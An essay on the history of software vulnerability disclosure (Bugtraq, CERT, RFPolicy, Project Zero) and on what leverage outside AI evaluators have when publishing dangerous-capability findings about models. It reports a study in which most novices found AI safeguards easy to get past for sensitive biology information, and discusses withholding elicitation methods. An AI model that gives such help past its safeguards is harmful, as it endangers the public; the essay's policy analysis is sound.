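# The threat of full disclosure, and what leverage AI evaluators have without it

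## Why a threat to publish can make a vendor act

Vulnerability disclosure means telling others about a security flaw in software. Someone who finds a flaw can tell the company that makes the software, its users or the public, and security researchers have argued for more than thirty years over whom to tell first and how much to say. Many of them believe companies fix flaws largely because someone might otherwise publish them. Outside organisations that now test AI models for dangerous abilities also have to decide what to publish, but it is much less clear that threatening to publish gives them the same leverage over an AI company.

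In 2018 a researcher published the details of an unfixed flaw in VirtualBox, an Oracle program that runs one operating system inside another. The security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote in *Oracle and "Responsible Disclosure"* (2018) that the researcher did so because Oracle had a history of ignoring reports and harassing the people who made them. Publication exposed VirtualBox users to attack, but Oracle could end the danger by fixing its code.

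In biology, by comparison, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, some using several leading AI models and some using only the internet. Across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, novices with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. Although the models had safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information. An evaluator who published the most useful exchanges in full would give them to the people it worries about, and the developer might have no update that removes the ability.

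It is uncertain how far such results carry over to a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models for eight weeks on tasks that model the making of a virus. Only 5.2% of the group with models completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the group with internet alone. A later pooled analysis estimated a 1.4-fold gain on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Much stronger models have since replaced those of mid-2025, but a developer facing an unwelcome test score can still point to the gap between written tests and laboratory work.

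### Terms

*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy. An attacker might use one to read private data or take over a computer. An exploit is working code or a method that uses a vulnerability. Researchers call a vulnerability a zero-day while no fix exists. The vendor is the company or project that makes the software and can issue a fix, usually an update called a patch. The finder is the person or group that discovers the vulnerability.

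Full disclosure means publishing the details of a vulnerability whether or not a fix exists. Under coordinated disclosure, which many people still call responsible disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. Some finders set a disclosure deadline when they report the flaw, and publish on that date even if the vendor has no fix. A finder can also announce the flaw without giving details, or stay silent, sometimes because of a non-disclosure agreement.

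In AI, the developer is the company that trains and releases a model. A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests the developer's models, such as METR, Apollo Research or SecureBio (several of whose staff worked on the novice study by Zhang and colleagues). A dangerous capability finding is evidence that a model can give substantial help towards serious harm, such as building a pathogen or attacking computer systems. Vendors usually never intended a vulnerability, but a dangerous capability may be the same skill that makes the model useful to a working virologist, which is one reason a developer may be unable to remove it cleanly.

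### Why vendors leave known flaws alone

The vendor pays for the engineering time, testing and new release needed to fix a flaw, while users bear most of the harm from an attack. *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (Schneier, 2007) describes this as an externality, the economic term for a cost that falls on someone other than the party causing it. Users who don't know about a flaw can't demand a patch or switch to a competitor, so the vendor loses little by waiting. Schneier argues that smart vendors treat vulnerabilities as a public relations problem, and that users who want patches need to make that problem worse.

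Schneier backs this with a short history. Researchers at first reported flaws privately, and vendors ignored them or threatened to sue. Researchers then announced that flaws existed but held back the details, and vendors called the flaws "theoretical" until an attacker built an exploit. Vendors began to patch routinely only once researchers published everything, as they did on the Bugtraq mailing list from 1993. Coordinated disclosure came later, and Schneier considers it a good idea only while full disclosure remains a threat. In his 2018 post on Oracle, he added that without regulations that enforce quick fixes, the threat of disclosure is the only incentive outsiders can impose on vendors.

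That history is a practitioner's recollection, and "only" is too strong. Schneier (2006), in *Faux Disclosure*, had made the broader claim that vendors acted only because of full disclosure itself. A contributor to the Shostack + Friends Blog (2006), in *"Faux" Disclosure*, replied that vendors act because of the threat of disclosure, and that publishing while a vendor is working promptly on a fix merely hurts users. Readers of that reply added that some customers test software themselves and demand repairs, and that some vendors look for their own flaws. One reader disagreed with the reply, arguing that finders should publish everything immediately because any delay lets the vendor bargain, and the finder is usually the weaker party.

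Regulators also apply some pressure. Householder and colleagues cite complaints by the US Federal Trade Commission against ASUS, HTC America and Fandango over poor handling of vulnerability reports. A more modest version of Schneier's claim has better support. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) reviews economics literature that includes evidence that disclosure shortens the time to a patch, which fits the idea that disclosure hurts vendors who delay.

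### Four conditions for a working threat

A threat of publication needs four things in order to work:

1. Freedom to publish: no contract, court or employer stops the finder.
2. Cost to the vendor: publication would lose the vendor money, customers or reputation.
3. An available fix: the vendor can end that cost by repairing the flaw.
4. Credibility: the vendor believes the finder will publish if it does nothing.

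Vendors have often attacked the first condition. *Boston Court's Meddling With "Full Disclosure" Is Unwelcome* (Schneier, 2008) argued that under forced secrecy vendors make inflated claims and leave vulnerabilities unfixed. Official advice has since moved closer to this view. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and four partner bodies, tells vendors to avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements and to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith. An AI evaluator that gets its access through a contract with the developer may have signed away some of its freedom to publish.

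How much publication harms a vendor varies a great deal between products. In the comments on Schneier's Oracle post, one person argued that Oracle had little reason to hurry to fix VirtualBox, because it gives the program away. Another answered that a free program still carries the company's name and goodwill.

The third condition is easy to overlook because software usually meets it. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder publishes whether or not the vendor acts, but the details of a repaired flaw do the vendor far less damage than the details of an open one. If the damage were the same either way, the vendor would have no reason to spend money on repairs.

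### The vendor's sum and the finder's sum

A simple calculation shows how the conditions fit together. Let C be the cost to the vendor of fixing the flaw now, L its loss if someone publishes the flaw unfixed, and p the chance, as the vendor sees it, that this happens. The vendor fixes the flaw when

p × L > C

In an invented example, a fix costs $200,000 and publication of the unfixed flaw would cost the vendor $1 million. If the vendor puts the chance of publication at 0.3, it expects to lose $300,000 by waiting, so it pays for the fix. If it puts the chance at 0.1, the expected loss is $100,000, so it waits. The break-even probability is C/L, the cost of the fix divided by the loss from publication, which is 0.2 here. The flaw is equally dangerous in both cases, but harm to users affects the vendor's calculation only where publicity turns it into lost business, which is the externality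 Schneier describes.

The sum assumes that a timely fix reduces the loss to zero and that the vendor cares only about averages. It also leaves out the quality of the patch, which a rushed vendor may skimp on. Patch quality is a central problem in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008), where the length of the protected period before disclosure affects both how fast the vendor produces a patch and how good the patch is.

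Part of p comes from the chance that another researcher may find the same flaw. Householder and colleagues cite an estimate that, after a year, others had discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the zero-days in one stockpile. In the invented example, that alone would give an expected loss of $57,000, much less than the price of a fix, so most of the pressure has to come from the finder who reported the flaw.

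So the vendor needs to guess what that finder will do, and the finder has a sum too. Let B be the benefit of publishing and H the harm. The finder publishes when

B > H

Publishing helps users, who can switch off the affected feature or change products once they learn of the flaw. It also shows other vendors that silence does not protect them, which raises their estimate of p next time. The harm comes from attackers who use the details and from retaliation against the finder, such as a lawsuit or the loss of future access. The effect on other vendors can make it reasonable to publish even when this particular disclosure does users more harm than good. Householder and colleagues describe disclosure as a repeated game in which people share what they learned between rounds, and they warn that vendors with a bad reputation may hear of flaws at the same time as the public.

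The threat's credibility depends on how H compares with B for the finder. A vendor that thinks H is larger will set p low, whatever the finder says. For ordinary software flaws, H is often tolerable, partly because attackers may find the flaw anyway, and publishing a flaw they already know about does little additional harm. Householder and colleagues collect estimates of the rediscovery rate that run as high as 22% a year for Android vulnerabilities.

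### When there is no fix

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain why software is well suited to openness. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Other fields lack some or all of these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from any ordinary key, and found no complete fix other than replacing the master-key system. Some viruses are hard to vaccinate against. A centrifuge blueprint helps a country build a nuclear bomb but doesn't help its neighbours build bunkers.

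A dangerous capability finding with no fix changes every term in the two sums. H rises because attackers can keep using what they learn for as long as the model is available. B shrinks because the people at risk from a pathogen are the general public, and most of them can do nothing useful with the warning. The developer can see both changes as well as the evaluator can, so it will conclude that a responsible evaluator is very unlikely to publish the details, and p falls towards zero.

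C may grow at the same time, since withdrawing the product could be the only complete remedy. Suppose, again with invented figures, that withdrawal would cost the developer $50 million and that the developer puts the chance of full publication at 0.01. The threat then works only if publication would cost the developer more than $5 billion. The developer may find it cheaper to lower p further, for instance by asking evaluators to sign a confidentiality clause, than to do anything about the model.

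This is the worst case, and real cases may be milder. Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about the publication of AI research, prompted by the debate over OpenAI's GPT-2 language model, not about tests of products already on sale. In their framework, defenders have an advantage when one party can impose a solution centrally. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter or restrict access for every user at once, which is quicker than getting millions of people to install an update. A developer cannot do this for a model that people have already downloaded.

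A filter is also a less definite fix than a patch. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a study of systems for reporting AI flaws, notes that AI models behave probabilistically and lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. A software vendor can usually show that a patched program no longer fails in the reported way, but an AI developer may be able to show only that its model gives dangerous help less often. The evaluator then has to decide how much less often is enough to withdraw the threat.

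### The layers of a finding

A finder can publish some parts of a finding and withhold others, but the two calculations so far assume that the finder publishes everything or nothing.

| Layer | Software vulnerability | Dangerous capability finding |
|---|---|---|
| That it exists | A program has a serious unfixed flaw | A model gives novices real help with pathogens |
| The score | A severity rating | How much more accurate novices became, or how they compared with experts |
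| The method | The steps that trigger the flaw | The prompts and tools that drew out the best answers |
| The outputs | A working exploit | The answers themselves |

Each layer has its own L and H. Announcing only that a problem exists helps attackers the least, but it still helps them. Householder and colleagues advise finders not to "tease", because in their experience a skilled person who knows that some feature has a flaw can find it. An attacker who sees a bare announcement about an AI model learns which product to try.

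Announcing a flaw without details may also put little pressure on the vendor. At the Black Hat security conference in 2006, David Maynor and Jon Ellch showed a video in which they took over an Apple laptop through another company's wireless card, but they declined to identify the card. An essay that Schneier quoted with approval in *Faux Disclosure* called this murky. His readers were soon arguing over whether the flaw was real and which company had to fix it, and a vendor can wait while people argue about those questions.

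A score is harder to dismiss. A figure like "4.16 times as accurate" lets people compare products and gives journalists, customers and officials something to quote, and it contains no instructions. But outsiders cannot check a score without knowing how the evaluator got it, and the danger starts to grow when the evaluator discloses the method. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some work on assessing dangerous capabilities as being in competitors' mutual interest, but cautions that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive to share.

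Who gains from each layer depends on skill. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people who could use a piece of knowledge but could not have discovered it. A method described in general terms mainly helps people who already know some biology. Complete answers, like a ready-made exploit, also help people who know much less. Those answers may add little to the developer's embarrassment once the score is public, so publishing this last layer can raise H a lot and L very little. For the score, H looks small, and L depends on whether customers, investors or regulators act on it.

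## Bugtraq and the vendors that did not patch, 1993 to 2002

Schneier credits the Bugtraq mailing list with making vendors patch routinely. Before the list, people who found flaws mostly reported them to one of two places, neither of which put much pressure on vendors.

One was CERT, the organisation that later produced the guide by Householder and colleagues. The US government set it up at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, after the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, infected several thousand computers. CERT took reports from finders, passed them to vendors and kept the details private, generally until a fix was ready. A vendor that never produced a fix could expect the details to stay secret, so p was close to zero in the vendor's calculation.

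The other was a closed mailing list. Neil Gorsuch ran the best known of these, Security Digest, also called Zardoz, from 1989 to 1991. He approved subscribers case by case, looking for people who really administered computer systems. Members disagreed about how much detail to post. *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*, a timeline by the security company Duo, describes cautious members who only hinted at new bugs, and others who thought the list useless unless posts explained exactly how to exploit a hole. Intruders hunted for the list's archives, and so many posts leaked that the hacker magazine Phrack made fun of the list. Some attackers could therefore read about flaws that most administrators had never heard of.

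### What Bugtraq published

Scott Chasin started Bugtraq on November 5, 1993, largely because of what he saw as CERT's failings. Bugtraq's policy was to publish vulnerabilities regardless of the vendor's response. The list had 2,500 subscribers by May 1995 and more than 40,000 by February 2000. Elias Levy, who wrote as Aleph One, moderated it from 1996 to October 2001. He recalled that vendors weren't making patches in the early days, so the list concentrated on how to fix their software.

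This purpose differs slightly from the one Schneier describes. Many subscribers were administrators, and a post could help them protect their systems the same day, even if the vendor never reacted.

Subscribers also doubted that secrecy protected anyone. In November 1994 one subscriber, Bennett Todd, suggested that vendors barely supported their operating systems and so preferred that only they and the most determined burglars knew how to break in. Walmsley (1994), in *full disclosure*, replied that many more people already knew, but gave no figures. Two days later Hobbit (1994), in *just what is full disclosure...?*, wrote that he learned little from an exploit script until he had taken it apart. He preferred a description that identified the faulty lines of source code and left readers to write the exploit themselves.

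By 1999 Levy's policy was milder than the list's reputation suggested. He wanted people who found a flaw to work with the vendor first, and to keep even the flaw's existence secret while the vendor was making a good-faith effort to fix it. Once a patch was out, he wanted full details published. He argued that attackers could work out the flaw from the patch anyway, while administrators needed the details to check that the patch worked, and he had seen many that didn't. In practice this was coordinated disclosure, with full disclosure reserved for vendors that ignored reports.

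### Firm and soft deadlines

Some suppliers denied the flaws that customers reported. Antonomasia (1999), in *full disclosure and vendor education*, caricatured a typical exchange in which a customer reports a specific, dangerous flaw and the supplier replies that it knows of no security issues with its industry-leading product. Antonomasia conceded that telling the public about a dangerous bug before telling the supplier was a real concern.

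A former employee of RepSec gave more specific accounts of two episodes from the late 1990s. RepSec was one of the companies involved, and the former employee was arguing that people who find vulnerabilities should set firm dates.

In mid-1998 RepSec found several vulnerable functions in a library that came with Solaris, Sun Microsystems' operating system. It told Sun and proposed to publish in two weeks. Sun asked for at least a month. When the two weeks ran out, RepSec held off because it worried that intruders would use the details. Sun kept asking for more time, saying it had to test the patch on older versions, and disputed which functions were vulnerable. After a little more than two months, one of RepSec's customers, who had seen the unpublished advisory, lost patience and posted the information to Bugtraq. Sun released a full patch within days.

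It seems unlikely that Sun would have patched a day after the original deadline if RepSec had kept to it, although the former employee was sure of this. Writing and testing patches for several versions of an operating system takes longer than a few days, so Sun had probably done most of the work during those two months. By then little work remained, and publication may only have hurried the release. RepSec's next reports about Sun products again met long delays, as one would expect if Sun had learned that RepSec would wait. Those delays are better evidence for setting firm deadlines.

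In June 1999 another company, eEye Digital Security, found a serious flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server program. It gave Microsoft one week before it would publish. Microsoft asked, somewhat rudely, for more time, but eEye published on schedule, and by this account Microsoft had its own advisory and a tested patch ready in time. Firas Bushnaq of eEye said some months later that Microsoft was now responding in hours instead of days. Microsoft's monthly security advisories also rose from five in June to nine in September, though this may only be because more people were reporting flaws.

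Weld Pond gave a similar account of Microsoft in 2000. He belonged to the L0pht, a hacker group that looked for flaws to expose and was well known for supporting full disclosure. In ZDNet's *Do security holes demand full disclosure?* he wrote that Microsoft and Lotus had recently produced fixes within two weeks of his reports. He had also spoken to researchers who never intended to publish, and vendors had responded to them very differently.

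That comparison bears on credibility, the fourth condition, because vendors had reason to expect publication from some of the finders but not from others. It is only an anecdote, and the L0pht was famous, so vendors may have hurried for other reasons. But Weld Pond knew how vendors had handled his own reports, and he had no doubt that some flaws would have stayed open for many months if their finders had not been about to publish.

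Not every vendor resented the pressure. Guninski, an independent finder, wrote on Bugtraq that he had published unpatched flaws in products from Microsoft, IBM, Netscape and Sun. Only one of the four complained about having too little time, and some of the others gave him awards. He supplied workarounds and asked why a vendor should wait four months to warn customers about a flaw they could avoid with a simple workaround.

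Other finders were less patient. In *Vedor Response and Reporting Vulnerabilities*, HellNbak complained of a rash of advisories from people who had contacted the vendor only three days earlier. If a vendor expects publication after three days no matter what it does, it has little reason to rush a patch it can't finish in time. Disputes over how much notice was fair led to written rules such as RFPolicy in 2000.

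### A vendor with no plans to fix

A later case, from 2007, went through the whole sequence of report, refusal, publication and patch. EZPhotoSales was a program that photographers installed on their websites to show pictures and sell prints. *EZPhotoSales 1.9.3 Multiple Vulnerabilities* (Fogie, 2007) described flaws, dated March 20, that let an attacker into the administrator's pages. From there the attacker could plant permanent code in the site's pages or upload programs to the server.

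The vendor did nothing for more than four months. On August 6 Fogie posted the advisory to Bugtraq, with links to detailed articles and a workaround, which was to password-protect two of the program's files. He included the vendor's response that it had no plans to fix the program and would release a replacement at some point. Secunia, a company that published security advisories, listed "Use another product" among its solutions, advice that hurts a small vendor about as directly as publication can.

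A patch appeared several days later, according to the Slashdot post *Full-Disclosure Wins Again* (twistedmoney99, 2007). The vendor had earlier said it wasn't sure it could fix everything without a rewrite.

One Slashdot reader thought the vendor had probably started work before the post, reasoning that no company would notice a post, confirm the flaws, correct the code and test an update in less than a week. The Sun case raises the same doubt, but it is weaker here because the vendor had said it had no plans to fix the program. Another reader wondered whether a hurried patch would block the published attack but leave the underlying hole open. The vendor's remark about a rewrite makes that quite plausible, and Arora and colleagues tried to model this problem of patch quality.

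The case met three of the four conditions: Fogie was free to publish, publication threatened sales, and some kind of fix was possible. The fourth, credibility, is harder to judge because neither Fogie's advisory nor the Slashdot post mentions any warning to the vendor that he would publish. The case is therefore evidence for the effect of publication but provides little evidence about threats. A threat that the vendor believed might have produced the same patch without the several days in which attackers had the details and users had only a workaround.

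### Tools for unskilled attackers

Marcus Ranum, the head of the security firm Network Flight Recorder, attacked full disclosure in a keynote at the Black Hat conference in 2000. According to Duo's summary of the talk, Ranum wanted professionals to keep vulnerabilities secret and stop building tools that exploit them. His main concern was "script kiddies", attackers who run other people's tools and couldn't find a flaw themselves. In his view, having fewer of them would let defenders see the serious threats more clearly.

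Some evidence supported him. *A Note on Security Disclosures* compared the daily number of defaced websites with the release dates of exploit code for seven vulnerabilities. Defacements rose briefly by a small amount after an exploit for Unix systems came out in January 1999, then grew very sharply over the following months. They also seemed to rise after the L0pht released an exploit in April for Cold Fusion, a program for building websites. Phrack had described other problems in Cold Fusion the previous December without detailed instructions. This fits the idea that releasing an exploit does more harm than describing a flaw, but the two Cold Fusion releases concerned different flaws, and a general rise in defacements during 1999 would make almost any release look harmful.

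Weld Pond accepted that secrecy would mean fewer script kiddies, but he thought worse attackers would replace them, who could find flaws themselves or buy them and count on using each one for many months. He also acknowledged that publication didn't stop programmers from repeating old mistakes or get users to install patches. InfoWorld's *Anti-hacking method of full disclosure under attack* (2000) addressed the related charge that researchers are liable for harm done with what they publish, and answered that by this logic a maker of steak knives would be liable too.

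Criticism of full disclosure grew sharply in 2001, after several worms had caused what Microsoft estimated to be billions of dollars of damage. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001), the manager of Microsoft's security response centre, named five worms, including Code Red and Nimda. He noted that each used a vulnerability for which someone had published step-by-step instructions. Some of the worms contained the same exploit code, and even the same file names, as the published instructions.

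Culp disputed the usual defences of publishing exploits. He argued that administrators don't need to know how a flaw works to install a patch, any more than people need to know how to cause a headache before they take an aspirin. He also argued that publication hadn't frightened users into protecting themselves. Vendors had released the patches before the worms appeared, in some cases a year before, but few people had installed them. He added that if openness about flaws always led to attacks, vendors would look for other ways to protect customers.

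Culp's evidence about the exploit code is strong, but it is less useful against the threat of publication. In these cases vendors had released patches, which is what full disclosure was supposed to make them do, and Culp didn't ask whether they would have done so under secrecy. He approved of finders who reported privately and then, once a patch was ready, published which products were affected, how much damage an attacker could do and how users could protect themselves. But he objected to publishing the method and the working exploit.

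Culp had compared publishing exploits to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema. Levy (2001) replied that Culp had missed the fact that the cinema was on fire, and that he seemed more comfortable with an "information dictatorship".

The SQL Slammer worm of January 2003 gave Culp's side another example. The researcher David Litchfield had demonstrated code for attacking Microsoft's SQL Server database at Black Hat in 2002. According to Duo, he later realised that Slammer's author might have used his code as a template, and he began to doubt whether publishing sample code was always worth it.

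### The thirty-day plan

In November 2001, after Culp's essay, Microsoft announced a coalition with five security firms (Bindview, Foundstone, Guardent, @Stake and Internet Security Systems). Poulsen (2001), in *Microsoft Reveals Anti-Disclosure Plan*, reported that members who found a vulnerability would leave any detail of how to exploit it out of their first public advisory and wait thirty days before releasing more. The coalition also meant to propose its rules as an internet standard and use that standard to press other researchers to comply.

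The plan's chief architect was Chris Wysopal of @Stake, who had until recently gone by the name Weld Pond. He said he wanted rules for vendors as strict as those for researchers. This could be consistent with his position the year before, when he had defended publication partly because it made vendors respond. A standard that bound vendors to a timetable could also have helped make them respond.

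Critics objected that members could still share the details during the thirty days with law enforcement, with one another and with clients who signed non-disclosure agreements. Levy called this arrangement an "information cartel" and said that it helped security firms look better to their customers. Marc Maiffret of eEye thought the plan would spare Microsoft embarrassment and drive independent researchers underground. Christopher Klaus of Internet Security Systems denied that anyone was forming a secret society and called the plan a process standard. All three had commercial interests; Levy was chief technology officer of SecurityFocus, which owned Bugtraq.

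Under the proposed standard, coalition members would have kept some leverage, because they could still embarrass a vendor by announcing that a flaw existed. But a vendor could have dismissed a vague advisory more easily than a detailed one, and researchers outside the coalition would have faced accusations of irresponsibility for saying more. One reader of Poulsen's article asked what would force Microsoft to patch if nobody published exploits. The standard was never adopted.

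### Schmehl's challenge

By January 2003, most of the evidence that publishing vulnerabilities got vendors to act had come from the people who published them. That month, a few days after the Slammer worm, Paul Schmehl, a security officer at the University of Texas at Dallas, asked for better evidence on Full-Disclosure, a mailing list then about six months old.

The argument had begun when the security firm Secure Network Operations said that it supported full disclosure but didn't think exploit code should go to everyone. ATD (2003), in *[Secure Network Operations, Inc.] Full Disclosure != Exploit Release*, explained that releasing exploits tended to harm the firm's clients. David Howe answered that vendors had tended to deny a flaw unless somebody published an exploit to prove it. He added that less skilled administrators needed a way to test their systems, although a harmless testing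 tool would serve them better than an exploit.

Schmehl suspected that the claim about denial was an urban legend. He asked for a documented case in which a vendor refused to produce a patch until someone released exploit code. The vendor must have received the report in writing and responded to it, and a patch within two weeks counted as timely. He excluded cases in which the exploit came out with the announcement or within two weeks of it.

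yossarian (2003), in *Full Disclosure != Exploit Release*, who had edited a Dutch security magazine, offered four cases from its archives.

| Product | Problem | What the vendor did |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America online banking | Kept login details on the user's computer | No fix in October 2001 after a report in June |
| InoculateIT, a virus scanner for email | An altered message header bypassed the scan of attachments | No fix a year after a report in October 1999, when the finder went public |
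| Novell NetWare 5 | Revealed the names of servers and user accounts | Denied in October 2000 that this was a security issue |
| Lotus Notes R5 | Gave no warning when someone had tampered with a signed message | No fix or formal advisory by October 2000, although the problem dated from May |

These cases support half of Howe's claim, because vendors did leave reported flaws open for months and at least one denied there was a problem. None of the cases ends with a patch, so they don't show that exploit code produces one. yossarian also admitted he couldn't prove the vendors had been "properly" notified, since nobody agreed on what that meant.

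Weld Pond praised Lotus in the same year. The company was fixing the L0pht's reports in two weeks while it left this flaw open for about five months. The flaws may have differed in difficulty or seriousness, but the difference in speed could also mean that Lotus responded faster to finders who had a reputation for publishing.

In the same discussion, Richard Smith (2003) gave evidence for Schmehl's side. He had written at least a dozen sample exploits and shared them with vendors and other researchers, and he knew of none that had become public. He thought vendors probably found most security holes themselves, and doubted that anyone had published code for many of those. If so, vendors do a good deal of patching without any threat from an outsider.

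Schmehl's test was useful, but it couldn't measure how well the threat of disclosure worked, which matters most here. It counted only cases where the threat failed and publication then succeeded. When a threat works, the vendor patches before the finder releases anything, so eEye's dealings with Microsoft and the L0pht's two-week fixes would fail the test. The Sun episode comes close to passing, because the vendor answered the report, delayed for more than two months, and then released a patch within days of the post to Bugtraq. EZPhotoSales later came closer still. Even in those cases, it is only probable that publication caused the patch. Stronger evidence would require comparing many vulnerabilities with and without a threat of disclosure.

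### Symantec buys Bugtraq's owner

By the time of Schmehl's post, Bugtraq belonged to Symantec, which sold antivirus software and had completed its purchase of SecurityFocus on August 6, 2002. Len Rose had started Full-Disclosure on July 9 because many people felt that Bugtraq had got worse. The new list opened about a week before the press reported the sale, so older complaints must explain a good part of why it started, although some accounts describe it as partly a protest against the sale.

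The sale did give finders a new reason to worry. Some noticed that their Bugtraq posts now waited over weekends for a moderator, while Symantec used information from some of the delayed posts in DeepSight, a service it sold to customers. Levy had warned a year earlier about security firms that would know of flaws before the public did, and many people now accused him of selling out. Bugtraq stayed in use for years (posts stopped in 2021, and the list relaunched in August 2026), but finders who distrusted Symantec could post to Full-Disclosure instead.

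## Fixed disclosure deadlines and their measured effect on patching

RepSec gave Sun a two-week deadline in 1998, did not enforce it, and faced long delays when it reported more flaws. Starting in 2000, some finders tried to avoid this kind of bargaining by publishing their terms in advance and applying them to every vendor.

### RFPolicy and CERT's 45 days

In June 2000, a researcher known as rain forest puppy announced one of the first written policies in a message to Bugtraq, *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (2000). He explained that vendors kept complaining that nobody had given them a chance, or that finders had broken an "unwritten" standard on notice. He promised to follow the policy in all his future disclosures, which would make both complaints harder to make.

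He revised the policy in October after receiving more than 400 suggestions. *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (2000) gave a vendor five working days to answer the finder's first email. If it didn't answer, the finder should publish. A vendor that did answer had to report its progress at least every five working days. The policy set no deadline for the patch, and a cooperative vendor could expect as much time as it reasonably needed.

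A vendor could escape this threat by sending an email. C in the vendor's calculation was only the effort of writing it, so even a small p was enough to get a reply, but getting a patch was harder. Sun kept answering RepSec for two months while asking for more time, and it could have done much the same under RFPolicy.

Rain forest puppy also discouraged finders from taking money or doing anything that could be mistaken for extortion. He wanted vendors to credit finders publicly instead. A demand to fix a flaw by a certain date can look like blackmail, and it is easier to defend if the finder gains nothing from the vendor's silence.

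CERT went further the same month. *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000) announced that from October 9 CERT would publish reported flaws after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed. For a vendor that had relied on CERT's silence, p rose from near zero to near one.

CERT could publish before its deadline if attackers were already using a flaw, or after it if the fix meant changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system, and it would negotiate other dates with vendors. It also refused to distribute exploits. Its policy gave finders a milder way to put pressure on vendors than releasing everything themselves, which CERT/CC (2000) said they often did to "coerce the vendors" when they saw no responsible way to publish.

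Some people thought CERT's 45-day disclosure deadline was too mild. Government Technology quoted Paller, research director at what is now the SANS Institute, who objected that "the bad guys don't need 45 days". Russ Cooper, another security specialist, thought CERT was trying to dispel the common belief that it held back a great deal.

### Why a deadline can beat both secrecy and immediate publication

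Arora and colleagues had bodies like CERT in mind when they built their 2008 model of disclosure. A "social planner", who cares about the total cost to everyone, chooses when to disclose a flaw. The vendor knows that date and chooses when to release a patch. In simplified form, the vendor picks its patch date t to minimise

C(t) + λ × D(t, T)

where C(t) is the cost of producing a patch by that date, D is the damage to users, T is the disclosure date, and λ is the share of the damage that the vendor bears. The planner wants to minimise C(t) + D(t, T), with all the damage included. Because λ is less than one, the vendor tends to patch later than the planner would like.

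Suppose, with invented figures, that a rushed patch on day 60 costs the vendor $300,000 and an unhurried one on day 180 costs $200,000. Until the flaw is patched, users lose $1,000 a day while it is secret and $20,000 a day once it is public. The vendor bears a tenth of these losses.

| Disclosure | Vendor's cost, patch on day 60 | Vendor's cost, patch on day 180 | Vendor patches on | Damage to users |
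|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never before a patch | $306,000 | $218,000 | Day 180 | $180,000 |
| On day 60 | $306,000 | $446,000 | Day 60 | $60,000 |
| Immediately | $420,000 | $560,000 | Day 60 | $1.2 million |

Immediate publication doesn't produce a patch any sooner than the deadline does, and it causes users twenty times as much damage. Secrecy saves the vendor $88,000 but costs users an extra $120,000. These figures illustrate the paper's main result that neither secrecy nor instant disclosure is best, and that the planner can shorten the protected period to make the vendor patch sooner.

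Arora and colleagues also let the vendor choose the quality of the patch, and found that a longer protected period doesn't always produce a better patch. Workarounds let the planner set a shorter deadline, because some users can protect themselves after publication, but users who can't may end up worse off.

The deadline works in this example only if the vendor believes the finder will publish. Suppose that on day 60 the patch is still 120 days away. Publishing then would cause $2.4 million of further damage, while staying quiet would cause $120,000. A finder who thinks only about these users will stay quiet, and a vendor that expects this will plan from the start to patch on day 180.

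Under a standing rule, the effect on other vendors matters more, because if a finder with hundreds of outstanding reports waives one deadline, p falls for every vendor that hears of it. The finder's reputation depends on keeping the rule. A vendor also has less reason to treat publication as a personal attack or to spend time pleading for special treatment, since its competitors face the same deadline.

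### Project Zero's 90 days

Google created Project Zero in 2014 to find unknown flaws in widely used software, including its competitors' products. Google's researchers had used coordinated disclosure for more than a decade and let vendors set the timetable. Project Zero (2019) recalled that many fixes had taken over six months and some had never come.

Each Project Zero report now includes the disclosure terms. If the vendor fixes the flaw within 90 days, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the fix. Otherwise it publishes at the deadline. If the vendor says it won't fix the flaw, Project Zero publishes immediately, reasoning that a bug the vendor doesn't consider worth fixing doesn't need to be kept secret. This makes the old tactic of calling a flaw theoretical much riskier for a vendor that isn't sure the flaw is harmless.

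The best-known missed deadline was an early one, for a Windows flaw that Project Zero reported in October 2014. The flaw could let an ordinary user gain greater control of a computer. Microsoft said in November that it planned a fix for February 2015 and asked whether this would be a problem. Project Zero answered that the 90-day limit applied to every vendor and type of bug, so the deadline was January 11. Microsoft moved the fix up to its January update, due on the 13th, and asked Google to wait two extra days.

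Project Zero published on the 11th. Chris Betz, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, complained that the decision felt more like a "gotcha" than a matter of principle, and that customers might suffer as a result.

The deadline probably brought this patch forward by about a month. This is better evidence than the Sun episode because Microsoft had named its preferred date before it knew that Google wouldn't move the deadline. But all of this benefit came from the threat of publication. By January 11 the patch was nearly out, so publication could do little to help Windows users and would expose them for two days, and the reason to go ahead was its effect on the next vendor facing a deadline.

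Google changed the rule the following month. Project Zero now allows up to 14 extra days if the vendor commits to releasing a fix within them, citing a case in which a monthly update was due two days after the deadline. ITPro's *Google's Project Zero bug reporting rules softened* reported that Google would publish an unpatched flaw only if the vendor was going to miss the deadline by more than two weeks. This was still a rule, because vendors knew about the extra time in advance and had to meet a condition to get it.

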